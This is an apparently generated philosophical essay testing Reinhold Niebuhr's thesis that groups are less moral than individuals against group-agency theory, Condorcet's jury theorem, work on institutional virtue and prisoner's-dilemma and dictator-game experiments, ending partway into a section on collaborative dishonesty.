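# Can Groups Be More Moral Than Individuals? Objections to Reinhold Niebuhr's Thesis

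## Niebuhr's claim that groups are less moral than individuals

Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) was an American Protestant theologian who argued that groups are less able than individuals to look beyond their own interests. He published the argument in 1932, and it has since influenced Christian ethics, political theory and the study of international relations. But some theologians hold that a church can be a different kind of group. Other critics answer that good institutions get selfish people to behave decently, or point to science and the professions, whose members hold one another to standards that few would keep alone. The dispute is now relevant to people who study how to prevent harm from AI systems, since many of them belong to companies or movements with interests of their own.

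Niebuhr came to his view as a pastor in Detroit, where he served a parish from 1915 to 1928, while the Ford Motor Company was transforming the city. According to a *Time* review of his last book, he thought Henry Ford's boast of a five-dollar daily wage was a sham, because most of Ford's workers had only sporadic employment and no insurance against unemployment, illness or old age. He then moved to Union Theological Seminary in New York, where he taught Christian ethics for about three decades. Darabos (2023) writes in *A Critical Student of Augustine* that *Moral Man and Immoral Society* made him a public figure well beyond the Protestant churches.

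### The thesis

Niebuhr (1932), in *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, calls people moral if they can consider interests other than their own when deciding what to do, and can sometimes put the advantage of others first. People have some natural sympathy, and reason gives them a sense of justice. Education can strengthen both until they can look fairly objectively at a situation in which they have something to lose. Niebuhr writes that all this is "more difficult, if not impossible" for groups. Every human group is less able to use reason to check its impulses, to step back and judge itself, and to understand what others need than its members are "in their personal relationships".

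Niebuhr's thesis is that groups show less self-criticism and more selfishness than their members show in personal relations. He compares the same people in two roles, as parents, friends and neighbours, and as citizens of a nation or members of a class, and he holds that they do worse in the second role.

Niebuhr aimed this claim at educators, social scientists and liberal clergy who expected the growth of reason or religious goodwill to bring harmony between groups. His chief example was the philosopher John Dewey, who blamed social stagnation largely on outworn traditions and a failure to use existing knowledge. Niebuhr considered this a teacher's natural bias. He thought the main obstacle was the economic interest of the classes that profited from the status quo, and that no amount of instruction would persuade them to give up that interest. He allowed that persuasion may establish just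 relations between individuals within a group, though never easily, but called this "practically an impossibility" between groups. He argued that the outcome between groups depends at least as much on each side's power as on the merits of its claim. He asked how much England would have granted India at a conference table if a campaign of non-co-operation had not forced the issue. His conclusion that justice needs coercion put him at odds with Christian pacifists. He later insisted that he had not meant it cynically, since the difference between individuals and groups does not oblige a group simply to follow its own interests.

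### Why groups behave worse

Niebuhr names two causes. One is that reason is a weak force within groups. Reason helps make an individual just by making him more consistent. Someone who approves of an impulse in himself but condemns it in his neighbour contradicts himself, and a reasonable person feels some pressure to correct that. A group has no single mind to feel this pressure. Its common purpose is unsettled and short-lived, so it depends on shared impulse to hold it together. *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism* (King, 1952), which Martin Luther King Jr. wrote as a graduate student at Boston University, quotes Niebuhr's remark that a larger group finds it harder to reach a common mind and is united more by momentary impulses.

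Most of Niebuhr's evidence for this claim comes from nations. He allows that every nation has some citizens who see its quarrels clearly and fairly, but they rarely prevail in a crisis. British liberals could not prevent the Boer War. The British government supported E. D. Morel's campaign against atrocities in the Belgian Congo while it wanted to put pressure on the Belgian king, and dropped the campaign once it had what it wanted. Nations also find it harder to sympathize with outsiders (people who are affected by a group's conduct but do not belong to it), because sympathy depends on seeing a need and nations know outsiders' needs only at second hand. Finally, criticism from within looks like disunity, and a society anxious to hold together has trouble telling the rebel who is better than its standards from the criminal who falls below them. This matters to the argument because Niebuhr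 holds that ethical action is impossible without self-criticism.

The other cause is collective egoism, the selfishness of a group as a group. In his introduction Niebuhr describes it as a compound of the members' own selfish impulses, which have more effect when united in a common cause than when each person acts on them separately. In later chapters he explains that a man whose wish for power and prestige is frustrated in daily life can satisfy it through his country's victories. The motive may also be financial, and Niebuhr quotes a British writer's estimate that every fifth man in Great Britain depended on the connection with India for his livelihood, directly or indirectly. But he thinks the motive is often mere vanity, which he finds even in people as refined as Ruskin and Tennyson.

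Unselfish loyalty also contributes to the selfishness of nations. A citizen who gives up comfort, money or even his life for his country really is acting less selfishly than a neighbour who cares only for his own household. Because the sacrifice is real, he feels he is following his conscience and stops asking what the country will do with what he has given. Those who govern then hold a great deal of power with few conditions. In Niebuhr's words, patriotism "transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism". Little of this generosity extends beyond the nation, since humanity as a whole is too vague an object to inspire devotion. Moral education may therefore fail to make nations less selfish, because people who have learned to care less about themselves may simply have more to give to their nation's ambitions. Niebuhr even says that a nation made up of people with the highest religious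 goodwill would still be less than loving towards other nations, because they could not fully imagine themselves in the position of foreigners and much of their goodwill would turn into loyalty at home.

This is the strongest part of his case because it does not depend on people being bad. It also explains the hypocrisy that he considers perhaps the most significant moral trait of nations. Individuals keep their private moral code, so when their group violates it, they invent noble explanations for the group's conduct. Looking back on the book after sixty years, Little (1993) likewise argues in *The Recovery of Liberalism* that when statesmen use moral language without criticising themselves, it distracts from their real motives.

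It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond nations. Niebuhr chose the nation as his main example because no other group of his day had such strong cohesion, such undisputed central authority or such clearly defined membership. A nation has police, an army, and ceremonies that make it vivid to people who will never meet most of their fellow citizens. A hospital or a learned society has few of these means to command loyalty, and its members usually have strong attachments elsewhere. Niebuhr does extend parts of the argument to smaller bodies, saying that other groups also rely on force or the threat of it to stay united, though to a lesser degree, and that large religious communities have used excommunication for this purpose. But his examples support his claim about "every human group" well for states and ruling classes, and only by analogy for other groups.

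### The qualifications he made in 1932

Niebuhr concedes in his introduction that his book's title draws the distinction between individuals and groups "too unqualifiedly", though he still thinks it a fair indication of the argument.

The words "moral man" are part of the exaggeration, because Niebuhr had no high opinion of individuals even then. He says that selfishness defeated in an obvious form returns in a subtler one, and that conscience is weaker than moralists suppose. He takes an example from the classicist Gilbert Murray. Achilles sacked a city and killed its king, Eëtion, but something held him back from stripping the body, and he burned the king in his armour with full honours. Murray admired this as conscience in its pure form. Niebuhr remarks that a cynic might say it only spared Eëtion's corpse an indignity and did not save his life.

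He also softens the "immoral society" side of his thesis. He thinks critical loyalty to one's own community is difficult but possible, and that nations would become materially less selfish if their governing groups lost their special economic privileges, because those groups would then have less to gain from foreign markets and investments. He doubts that this would end international conflict, and points out that nations fought wars before capitalism.

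Niebuhr makes his most important qualification in his third chapter, on religion. Many Christians who saw the First World War as a betrayal of their faith consoled themselves that Christianity had never been tried and so had not failed. Niebuhr replies that the religious spirit of love loses force for reasons that no revival can remove. It weakens as the community that professes it grows larger, as the relations in which people have to practise it become more impersonal and indirect, and as the situation they face becomes more complex.

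Niebuhr says little about size at this point. But his contrast between small sects and churches with "inclusive membership" suggests that a church that takes in nearly everyone cannot count on all its members being devout, just as a state cannot count on all its citizens being rational.

Niebuhr argues that impersonal relations weaken goodwill because it needs personal contact, or at least a vivid picture of someone's need. People are most generous to their own kin and, at the other extreme, to those who have no claim on them, such as the lepers whom the missionary Father Damien went to serve. Employees of a distant firm or foreign farmers facing a tariff are neither close enough nor strange enough to move them. Good intentions also don't settle what ought to be done in complex situations. Anyone can give a coin to a beggar, but a just settlement between creditor and debtor nations takes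 careful calculation, and Niebuhr suspects that the calculation may destroy the generous impulse that prompted it.

He then grants that the Quakers and other small religious communities have preserved the spirit of love more purely than the large churches. He takes part of this back in the next sentence, saying that this spirit has marked the lives of individual saints more than the life of any community, however small and intimate. He uses slavery as a historical example. Slaves had equal standing within the early church and individual Christians freed their own slaves, yet the church left the institution alone. Niebuhr concludes that the gospel could inspire individuals more readily than it could change social policy.

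This concession is larger than Niebuhr makes it sound. If love weakens with size, distance and complexity, then a small, close and simply organised group might come near to the standard its members keep in private. The thesis would then describe how groups get morally worse as they grow, and would no longer apply equally to all groups. The comparison with saints does not solve this problem, because saints are exceptional people and the thesis compares a group with its own members. Testing it against the Quakers would mean asking whether belonging to their community made ordinary Quakers treat outsiders better or worse. Niebuhr does not address that question in the chapter. He says only that high ideals can become the shared practice of intimate religious communities, and that such communities "do not conquer society".

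In a 1945 passage that King quotes with approval, the theologian Walter Muelder objected that Niebuhr had hardly done justice to the constructive part that perfectionist sects (groups whose members try to live wholly by their moral ideal) had played in history. Muelder wrote that the confidence such people draw from their faith can lift a real fellowship above both individual and collective egoism. King agreed that Niebuhr had left moral growth unexplained, although he found very little to dispute in Niebuhr's analysis of society at large. Muelder's claim is the right kind of answer to Niebuhr's thesis, but only the record of actual communities can confirm it.

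### The revision of 1965

Niebuhr returned to the subject at seventy-three in *Man's Nature and His Communities*, his last book. Darabos quotes its stated purpose, "to summarize, and to revise previously held opinions", and Time described it as partly a confession of past errors. Many of these errors were political, including his earlier confidence in socialism. He had also grown more sympathetic to Judaism and Catholicism, which he thought had never doubted that human life is essentially social.

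In the 1940s Niebuhr called the persistent self-regard of human beings "original sin". He later withdrew the term but kept the idea. He still thought the term historically and symbolically correct but, as Darabos reports, had come to judge it a "pedagogical error". Modern readers disliked the doctrine so much that they missed the observation behind it, and even the political philosophers who agreed with him took care to say they did not share his theology. Put plainly, his idea was that people have both self-regarding and social impulses, and that the self-regarding ones are stronger.

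Niebuhr also applied this to the title *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, passing on a friend's suggestion that a better one would have described man as not so moral and his communities as less moral still. He thereby concedes that individuals never deserved to be called moral, but he still ranks communities below the people who compose them, by a smaller margin.

Although the book is gloomier than its predecessor in some respects, Darabos finds the late Niebuhr less polemical and more hopeful about how both individuals and communities behave. In the same pages, Niebuhr faults Augustine, the church father whose political realism he had long admired, for describing earthly society as if self-love alone ruled it. In Niebuhr's final account, self-interest is the stronger motive in both individuals and groups, but not the only one.

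This later form of the thesis is harder to refute because it no longer depends on individuals being good. Examples of selfish people, or of groups that behave fairly well, do not count against it. A counterexample would have to be a group that treats outsiders better than its members would on their own.

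## What it means for a group to be better than its members

People who dispute Niebuhr's thesis may make different comparisons. They may compare a group's decisions with those its members would make alone, or a member's conduct inside the group with the same person's conduct elsewhere. They may also look at how a group treats its own members and how it treats outsiders. A group can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, so evidence about one does not settle the others.

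### Which comparisons would refute Niebuhr

A group's good treatment of its own members does not refute Niebuhr, because his account of patriotism already allows for generosity within a group. A congregation that pays its members' medical bills is therefore not a counterexample. But a group that favours its members does not confirm his thesis either, because individuals also favour their own families and friends. It would support him only if people favoured insiders more when acting as members of the group than they do in private life.

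Comparing a member's conduct inside and outside the group comes closer to what Niebuhr wrote than comparing members to the general public. It also accounts for the possibility that kind people join kind groups. Suppose a nurse is patient with strangers on her ward and rude to them on the bus. Her hospital seems to bring out her better side, and the patients, who are outside the group, benefit. A soldier may likewise become braver and less selfish in his regiment, but Niebuhr would ask what the regiment does with his courage. Better conduct inside a group counts against the thesis only if outsiders gain from it.

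The most direct test is whether a group reliably does right by outsiders when most of its members, deciding the same matter alone, would not. Such a group is less selfish than its members. Niebuhr wrote about "every human group", so one well-documented group of this kind would refute his claim taken literally. So would one group whose members treat outsiders better in their group roles than in private. Neither would refute the weaker claim that groups tend to be worse than their members. To refute that, a critic would have to pick many groups without regard to their reputations and find that they usually treat outsiders at least as well as their members would. A list of admirable groups would not be enough, because a critic could compile one even if most groups were bad.

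Niebuhr's own comparison between a citizen's kindness to a neighbour and the country's conduct abroad also changes both whether an individual or a group is acting and whether the person affected is near or distant. Most personal relationships are with people one knows, whereas nations mostly deal with strangers. The citizen might treat a distant stranger as coldly as the country does. A fair test would keep the outsider and the stakes the same and change only who decides, as laboratory experiments can. Niebuhr might reply that distance is part of acting through a group, since groups affect people whom their members would never otherwise meet. That is often true, but distance would then be responsible for much of the group's worse conduct.

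### How a group can overrule most of its members

Niebuhr thought that a group has no single mind to keep it consistent, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets out the usual form of this position. An agent has states that work as beliefs and goals, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. A group can do all this through procedures such as majority voting, without any collective consciousness. The main evidence that such a group is more than its members is that it can reach decisions that few or none of them would reach.

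An invented case shows how this happens. A water company has a three-member board whose rule is to warn the public about a hazard if the hazard is serious and the board caused it. The members judge as follows.

| | Is the hazard serious? | Did the board cause it? | Should the board warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

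If the board votes directly on whether to warn, it stays silent by two votes to one. If it votes on the two premises and applies its rule to the results, it warns the public against the wishes of B and C. The outcomes differ because a different majority supports each premise, and only A belongs to both majorities.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes this pattern from the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who found it in courts where several judges decide a case together. He calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. In one of his examples, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the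 danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each would vote against the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so if the group reasons from those votes, it makes a sacrifice that none of them supports.

The dilemma also arises over time, even in groups whose members vote the same way for different reasons. Suppose the water board voted in spring that a certain level of lead was serious, and in summer that its own pipes had raised the lead to that level. When someone proposes a warning in autumn, those votes already imply an answer. If the board accepts that answer, it holds itself to its own standards. This partly answers Niebuhr, because written minutes, and a chair who insists on them, can help keep a group consistent, much as a sense of consistency does for an individual.

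The answer is only partial because a consistent group is not necessarily a good one. Nothing in the case suggests that B and C are selfish, since each honestly believes that the facts do not satisfy the rule. If the hazard is serious and the board did cause it, the procedure corrects two mistaken members. But if B is right about the cause, the board takes the blame for something it did not do.

The same procedure can also harm outsiders. In another of Pettit's examples, three judges must grant a new trial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges would therefore grant a new trial, but a majority rejects each ground, so a court that votes on each ground separately refuses one. A bad rule can have a similar effect. Suppose the water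 board's rule was to keep quiet if the evidence was disputed and a warning would hurt the share price. With the same pattern of votes as before, the board would conceal a hazard that two of its members would have disclosed.

Self-interest can also affect the votes on the premises. If B dreads the warning, he can block it by denying that the hazard is serious, which removes the majority for that premise. Alexander and Morley (2021) raise a broader doubt in *Accounting for groups*, arguing that the axioms in List and Pettit's theory are neither a natural description of how groups judge nor a natural set of requirements for how they should. The arithmetic of the board case holds even if they are right, but it doesn't show how often real groups reason this way.

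Some procedures may keep a group from considering outsiders at all. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and has control over which one it takes. Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME, whose decision procedure excludes any reason to put the environment before profit. ACME cuts down the forest around a village in the Amazon and pollutes the groundwater. By List and Pettit's conditions, ACME seems to have an excuse because it could not have chosen otherwise, yet many people would still blame it. Piovarchy proposes blaming a group for the judgement its conduct expresses, in this case that harm to the villagers is no reason to stop. List and Pettit thought that a group like this was possible but unlikely in practice. Niebuhr would probably have seen a milder form of this failure to consider outsiders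 in most nations.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared interests

If three people can make a mistake, a larger board may seem safer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved that it is, under two conditions. All members must have the same chance *p* of being right, and it must be greater than one half. Their judgements must also be independent, so that learning that one member is right gives no clue about whether another is. For a group with an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is right is then

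P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* members out of *n*. The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the members are right.

If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. The figure rises to about 75% with eleven members and about 98% with a hundred and one. The effect reverses when each member is right less than half the time. At 40%, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

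Applying this to morals assumes that there is a right answer about what a group owes to outsiders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), that answer can come from a standard that a society has already settled on, as long as the vote itself does not create the answer, so the assumption need not be a deep metaphysical commitment.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Members who vote in secret do not influence one another's votes, but they have usually seen the same evidence and learned the same ways of thinking about it, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A common interest can have the same effect. The employees of a firm, for example, may all find it easier to believe that its product is safe.

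Suppose that a shared interest misleads everyone on one question in five, and that on the other four each member has a 75% chance of being right. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the earlier example. A group of eleven such members is right about 77% of the time. But no group of them, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time, because all the members are wrong on a fifth of the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result. If members are right more often than not over the whole range of circumstances, then as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that those circumstances favour neither side.

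This restates Niebuhr's worry. He thought that groups judged badly where their own interests were at stake, not on everything, and these are the questions on which the members' errors coincide. Suppose the shared interest is weaker, so that each member still has a 40% chance of being right on those questions. One member deciding alone would then do better than eleven voting together, and the majority in a very large group would almost always be wrong. The group's overall record could still look good, because its size is an advantage on everything else. This is also consistent with Niebuhr's quarrel with Dewey, since education may make people more accurate mainly on questions where they have nothing to lose.

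Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this tension between independence and competence arises in most theorems of this kind. Votes become independent only once the analyst has accounted for every influence the members share. But some of those influences are misleading, and members exposed to them are likely to do worse than a coin toss. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

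The analysis also suggests that adding members who do not share the current members' interest, such as people who drink the water, might help the water board on questions where that interest misleads it. Adding more members with the same interest will not help on those questions. Discussion could help too, since it gives each member the others' information, but it can also spread a mistake.

One version of Condorcet's theorem covers voters who consider only their own interests. Under suitable assumptions, a large electorate in which each person votes for what seems best for himself will usually choose what is best for most of its members. This is encouraging for democracy, but it doesn't protect outsiders, who have no vote. A nation may be very good at choosing the tariff that suits most of its citizens, and that tariff may harm foreign farmers. The theorem is also only about judgement, and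 a group that knows its obligations to outsiders may still decide not to meet them.

### Whether a group can be virtuous

A group with a settled disposition to treat outsiders well would be a much better counterexample to Niebuhr's thesis than a group that helps them once through a lucky pattern of votes. Philosophers have asked whether a group can have such a disposition, and whether it would count as a virtue.

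Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, argues that a group can be better than its members. She holds that some groups have features their members lack as private individuals, and so rejects the view that a fair-minded jury is simply one with enough fair-minded members. She imagines the committee of an amateur dramatics society whose members, as local residents, would not be sorry to see the society close, because it takes up all the parking places on Thursday evenings. As committee members, they still work hard to keep it going. They have what Margaret Gilbert calls a joint commitment, which means that they have openly agreed to pursue the goal together and may rebuke anyone who drops it.

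On Fricker's account, a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit themselves to a good motive, or to a good end that they pursue with skill, and if the group reliably achieves what it aims at. The four soldiers of a night watch can be vigilant as a team if each watches in a different direction, even if they do so only because they were trained to. Fricker does not credit a group with virtue for good results that its members were not aiming at. In her example, the members of a debating society are all prejudiced, but their prejudices cancel out, so their discussions are neutral even though nobody is trying to be fair.

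Fricker does not require every member to have the motive privately. A few people on an appointments committee may care strongly about equal opportunities while the rest, whom she calls "passengers", go along with them. She thinks that even a committee made up only of passengers could be virtuous if it reliably treated applicants equally and worked within an institution with good procedures. But she denies that procedures can be virtuous by themselves, because they have no will. They matter because they encourage the people who carry them out to act well.

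The appointments committee is Fricker's most useful example for judging Niebuhr's thesis, because the applicants are outsiders. If the members cared little about equal treatment but together gave applicants a fairer hearing than they would have given when hiring alone, the committee would be better than its members. But the committee is imaginary, and Fricker does not try to show how common such committees are.

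Cordell (2017), in *Group Virtues*, accepts much of this description but denies that the virtue belongs to the group. He agrees that the drama committee's commitment comes from the attitudes its members adopt as committee members, not from their private feelings. But in his view the commitment consists entirely of those attitudes, so the group has no further virtue of its own. Similarly, he thinks a mountain rescue team's courage is the courage its members show as rescuers.

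Cordell also criticises the philosopher Donald Beggs's bolder theory that a group can have a virtue that appears nowhere in its members' attitudes. Beggs imagines a quilting group of elderly middle-class women who could raise money for an expensive hospice near their town. Partly influenced by celebrities, they decide that it would be more satisfying to help people unlike themselves, and they raise money for people with AIDS in the inner city. The effort succeeds and becomes a habit. Beggs credits the group with "radical tolerance", although no member has become tolerant enough to do this of her own accord. Cordell replies that a virtue requires an agent who can reflect on its value, which a habit cannot do. If Beggs counts the habit as a virtue simply because it does good, he no longer needs the idea of a group agent.

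Another objection is that groups cannot care about people. Piovarchy reports an argument by the philosopher Thompson that groups can have attitudes only towards propositions. On this view, a company can accept that it has done wrong and apologise, but it cannot care about the person it has harmed, so it cannot really feel guilt. One possible reply is to define caring by what a group values and how it acts. A company might then count as caring about its workers if it buys them safety equipment at the expense of its long-term profits.

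Cordell seems right that a group's virtue depends on what its members think and do in their roles, but this does not help Niebuhr much. If people behave better towards outsiders as members of a committee than they do elsewhere, the committee is a counterexample to his universal claim, whether the credit belongs to the group or its members. The quilting group would also be a counterexample if it existed, since it helps people whom its members would not have helped by themselves. Cordell's criticism matters more for whether such behaviour lasts. He argues that a group best sustains a good habit when at least some members see its value, and nobody in Beggs's example does.

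Fricker's most detailed real case concerns vice. In 1993 a gang of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, in London. The Macpherson report of 1999 on the police investigation found institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police, which it defined as a collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. The officers at the scene failed to follow up what they heard from Lawrence's friend Duwayne Brooks, who was also a victim of the attack. Fricker stresses that the finding did not imply that individual officers held racist views, because many members of a group may only go along with the attitudes it sustains in its canteen. This is close to what Niebuhr would expect, although the report could not show how the same officers would have treated Brooks if each had met him alone.

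## What experiments show about groups and individuals

The Macpherson inquiry could not compare how the same officers behaved alone and as a group. Experiments can make a similar comparison by giving individuals and groups the same choice, with the same money at stake for each person, and measuring which treat the other side worse. Social psychologists have run such experiments for decades, and some connect their work with Niebuhr. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) quote his later remark that groups pursue their ends more ruthlessly, arrogantly and hypocritically than individuals do. Most of the experiments find that groups do behave worse, though not always for the reasons Niebuhr gave.

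### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides each choose to cooperate or compete without knowing the other's choice. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used the following payoffs, in credits that players expected to exchange for a reward.

| | The other side cooperates | The other side competes |
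|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 60 each | 20 for you, 80 for them |
| You compete | 80 for you, 20 for them | 40 each |

Whatever the other side does, a player earns 20 more by competing, and the other side loses 40. Each side gets 60 if both cooperate but only 40 if both compete. The game comes fairly close to measuring what Niebuhr meant by selfishness, because a player who competes gains a little by making someone else lose more. But people also compete out of fear. A player who expects the other side to compete may do the same to avoid getting only 20.

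Wildschut and Insko recruited 398 students at the University of Southampton. They told some that they would deal with one other student. They told the rest that they belonged to a group of about ten, that their group would deal with another group, and that each group would decide by majority vote. Each person's payoffs were the same in both cases. When the two sides had equal power, 43% of individuals and 69% of group members chose to compete.

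In other versions of the game, one side had more control over its own payoff or over the other side's. Players with more power competed 80% of the time and players with less power 65%. In these versions, groups and individuals often competed at similar rates. For example, among players with more control over the other side's payoff, 84% of individuals and 87% of group members competed. Across all versions, the rates were 63% for individuals and 74% for group members, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

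Wildschut and Insko found no reliable evidence that the gap between groups and individuals depends on power, though they acknowledge that their experiment could have missed a small effect. But Niebuhr compared private citizens, who have little power over strangers, with nations, which have a great deal. Some of the contrast he saw may come from power, which makes individuals ruthless too.

### The discontinuity effect

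In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups dealing with groups generally compete more than individuals dealing with individuals. They explain this by two motives that are stronger between groups: fear of what the other side will do and greed for what one's own side can get. The psychologist John Thibaut named the finding the discontinuity effect, because hostility between groups contrasts so sharply with the friendliness of the people in them.

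The review also identifies four conditions that change the size of the effect:

- The gap is wider when the opponent chooses freely, or when the experimenter has fixed the opponent to cooperate, than when the opponent answers in kind. Exploiting someone pays badly if they will retaliate.
- It is wider when group members make one decision together than when each decides separately.
- It is wider when the participants can talk freely. Talk helps two individuals reach an agreement that both believe in, but groups trust each other's promises less.
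- It is wider when the two sides' interests conflict severely.

Nations usually decide collectively, negotiate with one another and have serious conflicts of interest, so three of these conditions suggest that the effect would be strong in the cases Niebuhr cared about most. The condition about opponents also fits his argument that justice between groups depends on the weaker side having some power to resist, since groups in these experiments behave more like individuals when the other side can retaliate.

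Greed could be stronger in groups because members encourage one another to compete or can hide behind the group's decision. They may also feel that they owe it to the group to compete, or tell themselves that they are doing it for the others. These last two reasons resemble Niebuhr's argument that loyalty turns unselfish people into supporters of a selfish nation, and Wildschut and Insko cite evidence for it. People who are prone to guilt compete less than others when they act as individuals, but compete more when experimenters draw attention to the interests of their group. A separate study of negotiation found that people who define themselves by their ties to others used power more kindly towards another individual, but more exploitatively when they negotiated for a group.

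### Acting as a group and facing one

When two groups compete, each is both acting as a group and facing one. Only acting as a group bears directly on Niebuhr's thesis. If people distrust groups, even a decent individual might compete against one in self-defence, and some of the discontinuity effect would then come from distrust of the opposing group.

*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) reports an experiment that separated the effects of fear and greed. Participants in sets of three played against what they believed to be another set of three. Depending on the version, a majority vote bound both sets, only the participants' own set, only the opposing set, or neither. Participants competed least when the vote bound neither set and most when it bound both. The two versions in which it bound only one set fell in between and did not differ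 significantly from each other. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* explains that such designs usually assume that fear should grow with the number of opponents, and greed with the number of people on one's own side. On that reading, fear and greed each contribute to the effect, but neither explains all of it.

This test supports a weaker form of Niebuhr's thesis. People become more competitive when they decide as a group, even if their opponents act as individuals. But a person acting alone becomes about as competitive when facing a group, so the gap in competitiveness between the two-group game and the two-person game overstates how much worse belonging to a group makes people.

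The experiments give less support to Niebuhr's suggestion that goodwill weakens as a community grows. McGlynn, Harding and colleagues (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, had 487 students play ten rounds either as individuals against individuals or as individuals against groups of two to eight. Play was less cooperative when a group was involved, but the size of the group made no difference. Individuals and groups distrusted each other before play began. If the same holds more widely, keeping a community small would not prevent this loss of cooperation. However, the largest groups had only eight students, and Niebuhr was thinking of societies too large for their members to know one another.

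### How members influence one another

The 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues shows how a group can push its members towards competition. The participants, 236 women at Southampton, sat in cubicles on two sides of a laboratory. Each talked by video for a minute with the person opposite and then chose whether to cooperate or compete. In the group version, the three people on each side expected to share their earnings equally. The experimenters told half the participants that they would later meet the others on their side to discuss their choices, and told the rest that nobody would find out what they chose.

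Among those who expected their choices to stay private, 17% of individuals and 26% of group members competed, not a statistically significant difference. Among those who expected to explain themselves, individuals competed 14% of the time and group members 50%. About half of the group members said the others on their side wanted competition, compared with roughly one in seven individuals.

A norm is a standard that members of a group expect of one another, and the norm here was to favour one's own side. The members had not discussed this norm but assumed it, and they obeyed it because they expected to face their partners. Niebuhr emphasised the group's lack of self-criticism, but these participants worried about criticism from inside the group, because they expected their partners to blame them for being too generous.

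Discussion can have a similar effect. Wildschut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people first chose privately whether to compete or cooperate, then talked in groups of three until they agreed. Groups competed in 91% of cases when two of the three members had wanted to compete, but cooperated in only 48% when two had wanted to cooperate.

This can make most groups selfish even when most people are cooperative. Suppose that 60% of people would cooperate if they decided alone, that they form groups of three at random, and that unanimous groups always do what their members want. About 65% of the groups would cooperate under a plain majority vote, but only about 45% would with the rates of persuasion in the experiment. Discussion would make many groups more selfish than most of their members, as Niebuhr would predict. In the water board example, by contrast, a rule about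 premises could make a board more public-spirited than two of its three members.

### Replications and other cultures

The effect has appeared in more than one game and more than one country. Wildschut and Insko list experiments that found it among Dutch and Japanese participants, and others that found it when people traded folded paper figures instead of choosing from a table of payoffs. Researchers also found it in diaries that people kept of their daily dealings with others. The 2025 experiment is a replication, and larger than all but one of the 48 experiments in an earlier meta-analysis. But its sample was mostly young, white, British and female, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

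Some evidence suggests that culture changes how a group influences its members. Michele Gelfand and Anu Realo found in 1999 that when negotiators had to answer to their group, those with individualist values became more competitive and those with strongly collectivist values became more cooperative. Their negotiation task differed from the prisoner's dilemma, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, being answerable to a group does not always make people harsher towards outsiders, and the effect would depend on what members believe the group expects.

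### Whether teams give less

In the dictator game, one side receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to the other, which has no say. The first side has no reason to fear exploitation, so the amount it keeps is a fairly direct measure of how much it values its own gain over an outsider's.

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui reported in 1997 that teams gave more than individuals in the team dictator game. Niebuhr's universal claim implies that no team will give away more than its members would have given alone. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2009) tested the question again in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*. They had the same people decide both alone and in teams, so they could compare each team with its own members, as the thesis requires. The teams were more selfish than the individuals.

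They also found that the most selfish member had the strongest influence on what the team did. Suppose three people have 100 euros to divide with a stranger. Alone, one would give 50, another 30 and the third nothing. If the team averaged their wishes, it would give about 27. If the most selfish member has the most influence, it may give only 10.

This might happen because selfishness is easier to defend within a group. A member who wants to keep the money can present this as loyalty to the others, since they will share it. A member who wants to give more has to ask the others to give up their own money as well, which can seem presumptuous. This explanation goes beyond what the experiment measured, but it fits the evidence that groups talk their cooperative majorities out of cooperating.

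The titles of Cason and Mui's paper and the later paper both refer to group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already lean. Polarisation could make a team of generous people more generous and a team of selfish people more selfish, so results might differ with the people and the setting. According to Luhan and colleagues, most studies of team decisions find teams more selfish, less trusting and less altruistic than individuals. Cason and Mui's result therefore weakens the claim that every group is worse than its members, but does little to weaken the claim that groups tend to be worse.

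### Lying together

When groups are selfish towards outsiders, they often lie in ways that benefit all their members. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) give the example of Volkswagen engineers who worked together to cheat on emissions tests. Their meta-analysis covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in experiments using 21 tasks, where groups could earn more by lying and faced no punishment.

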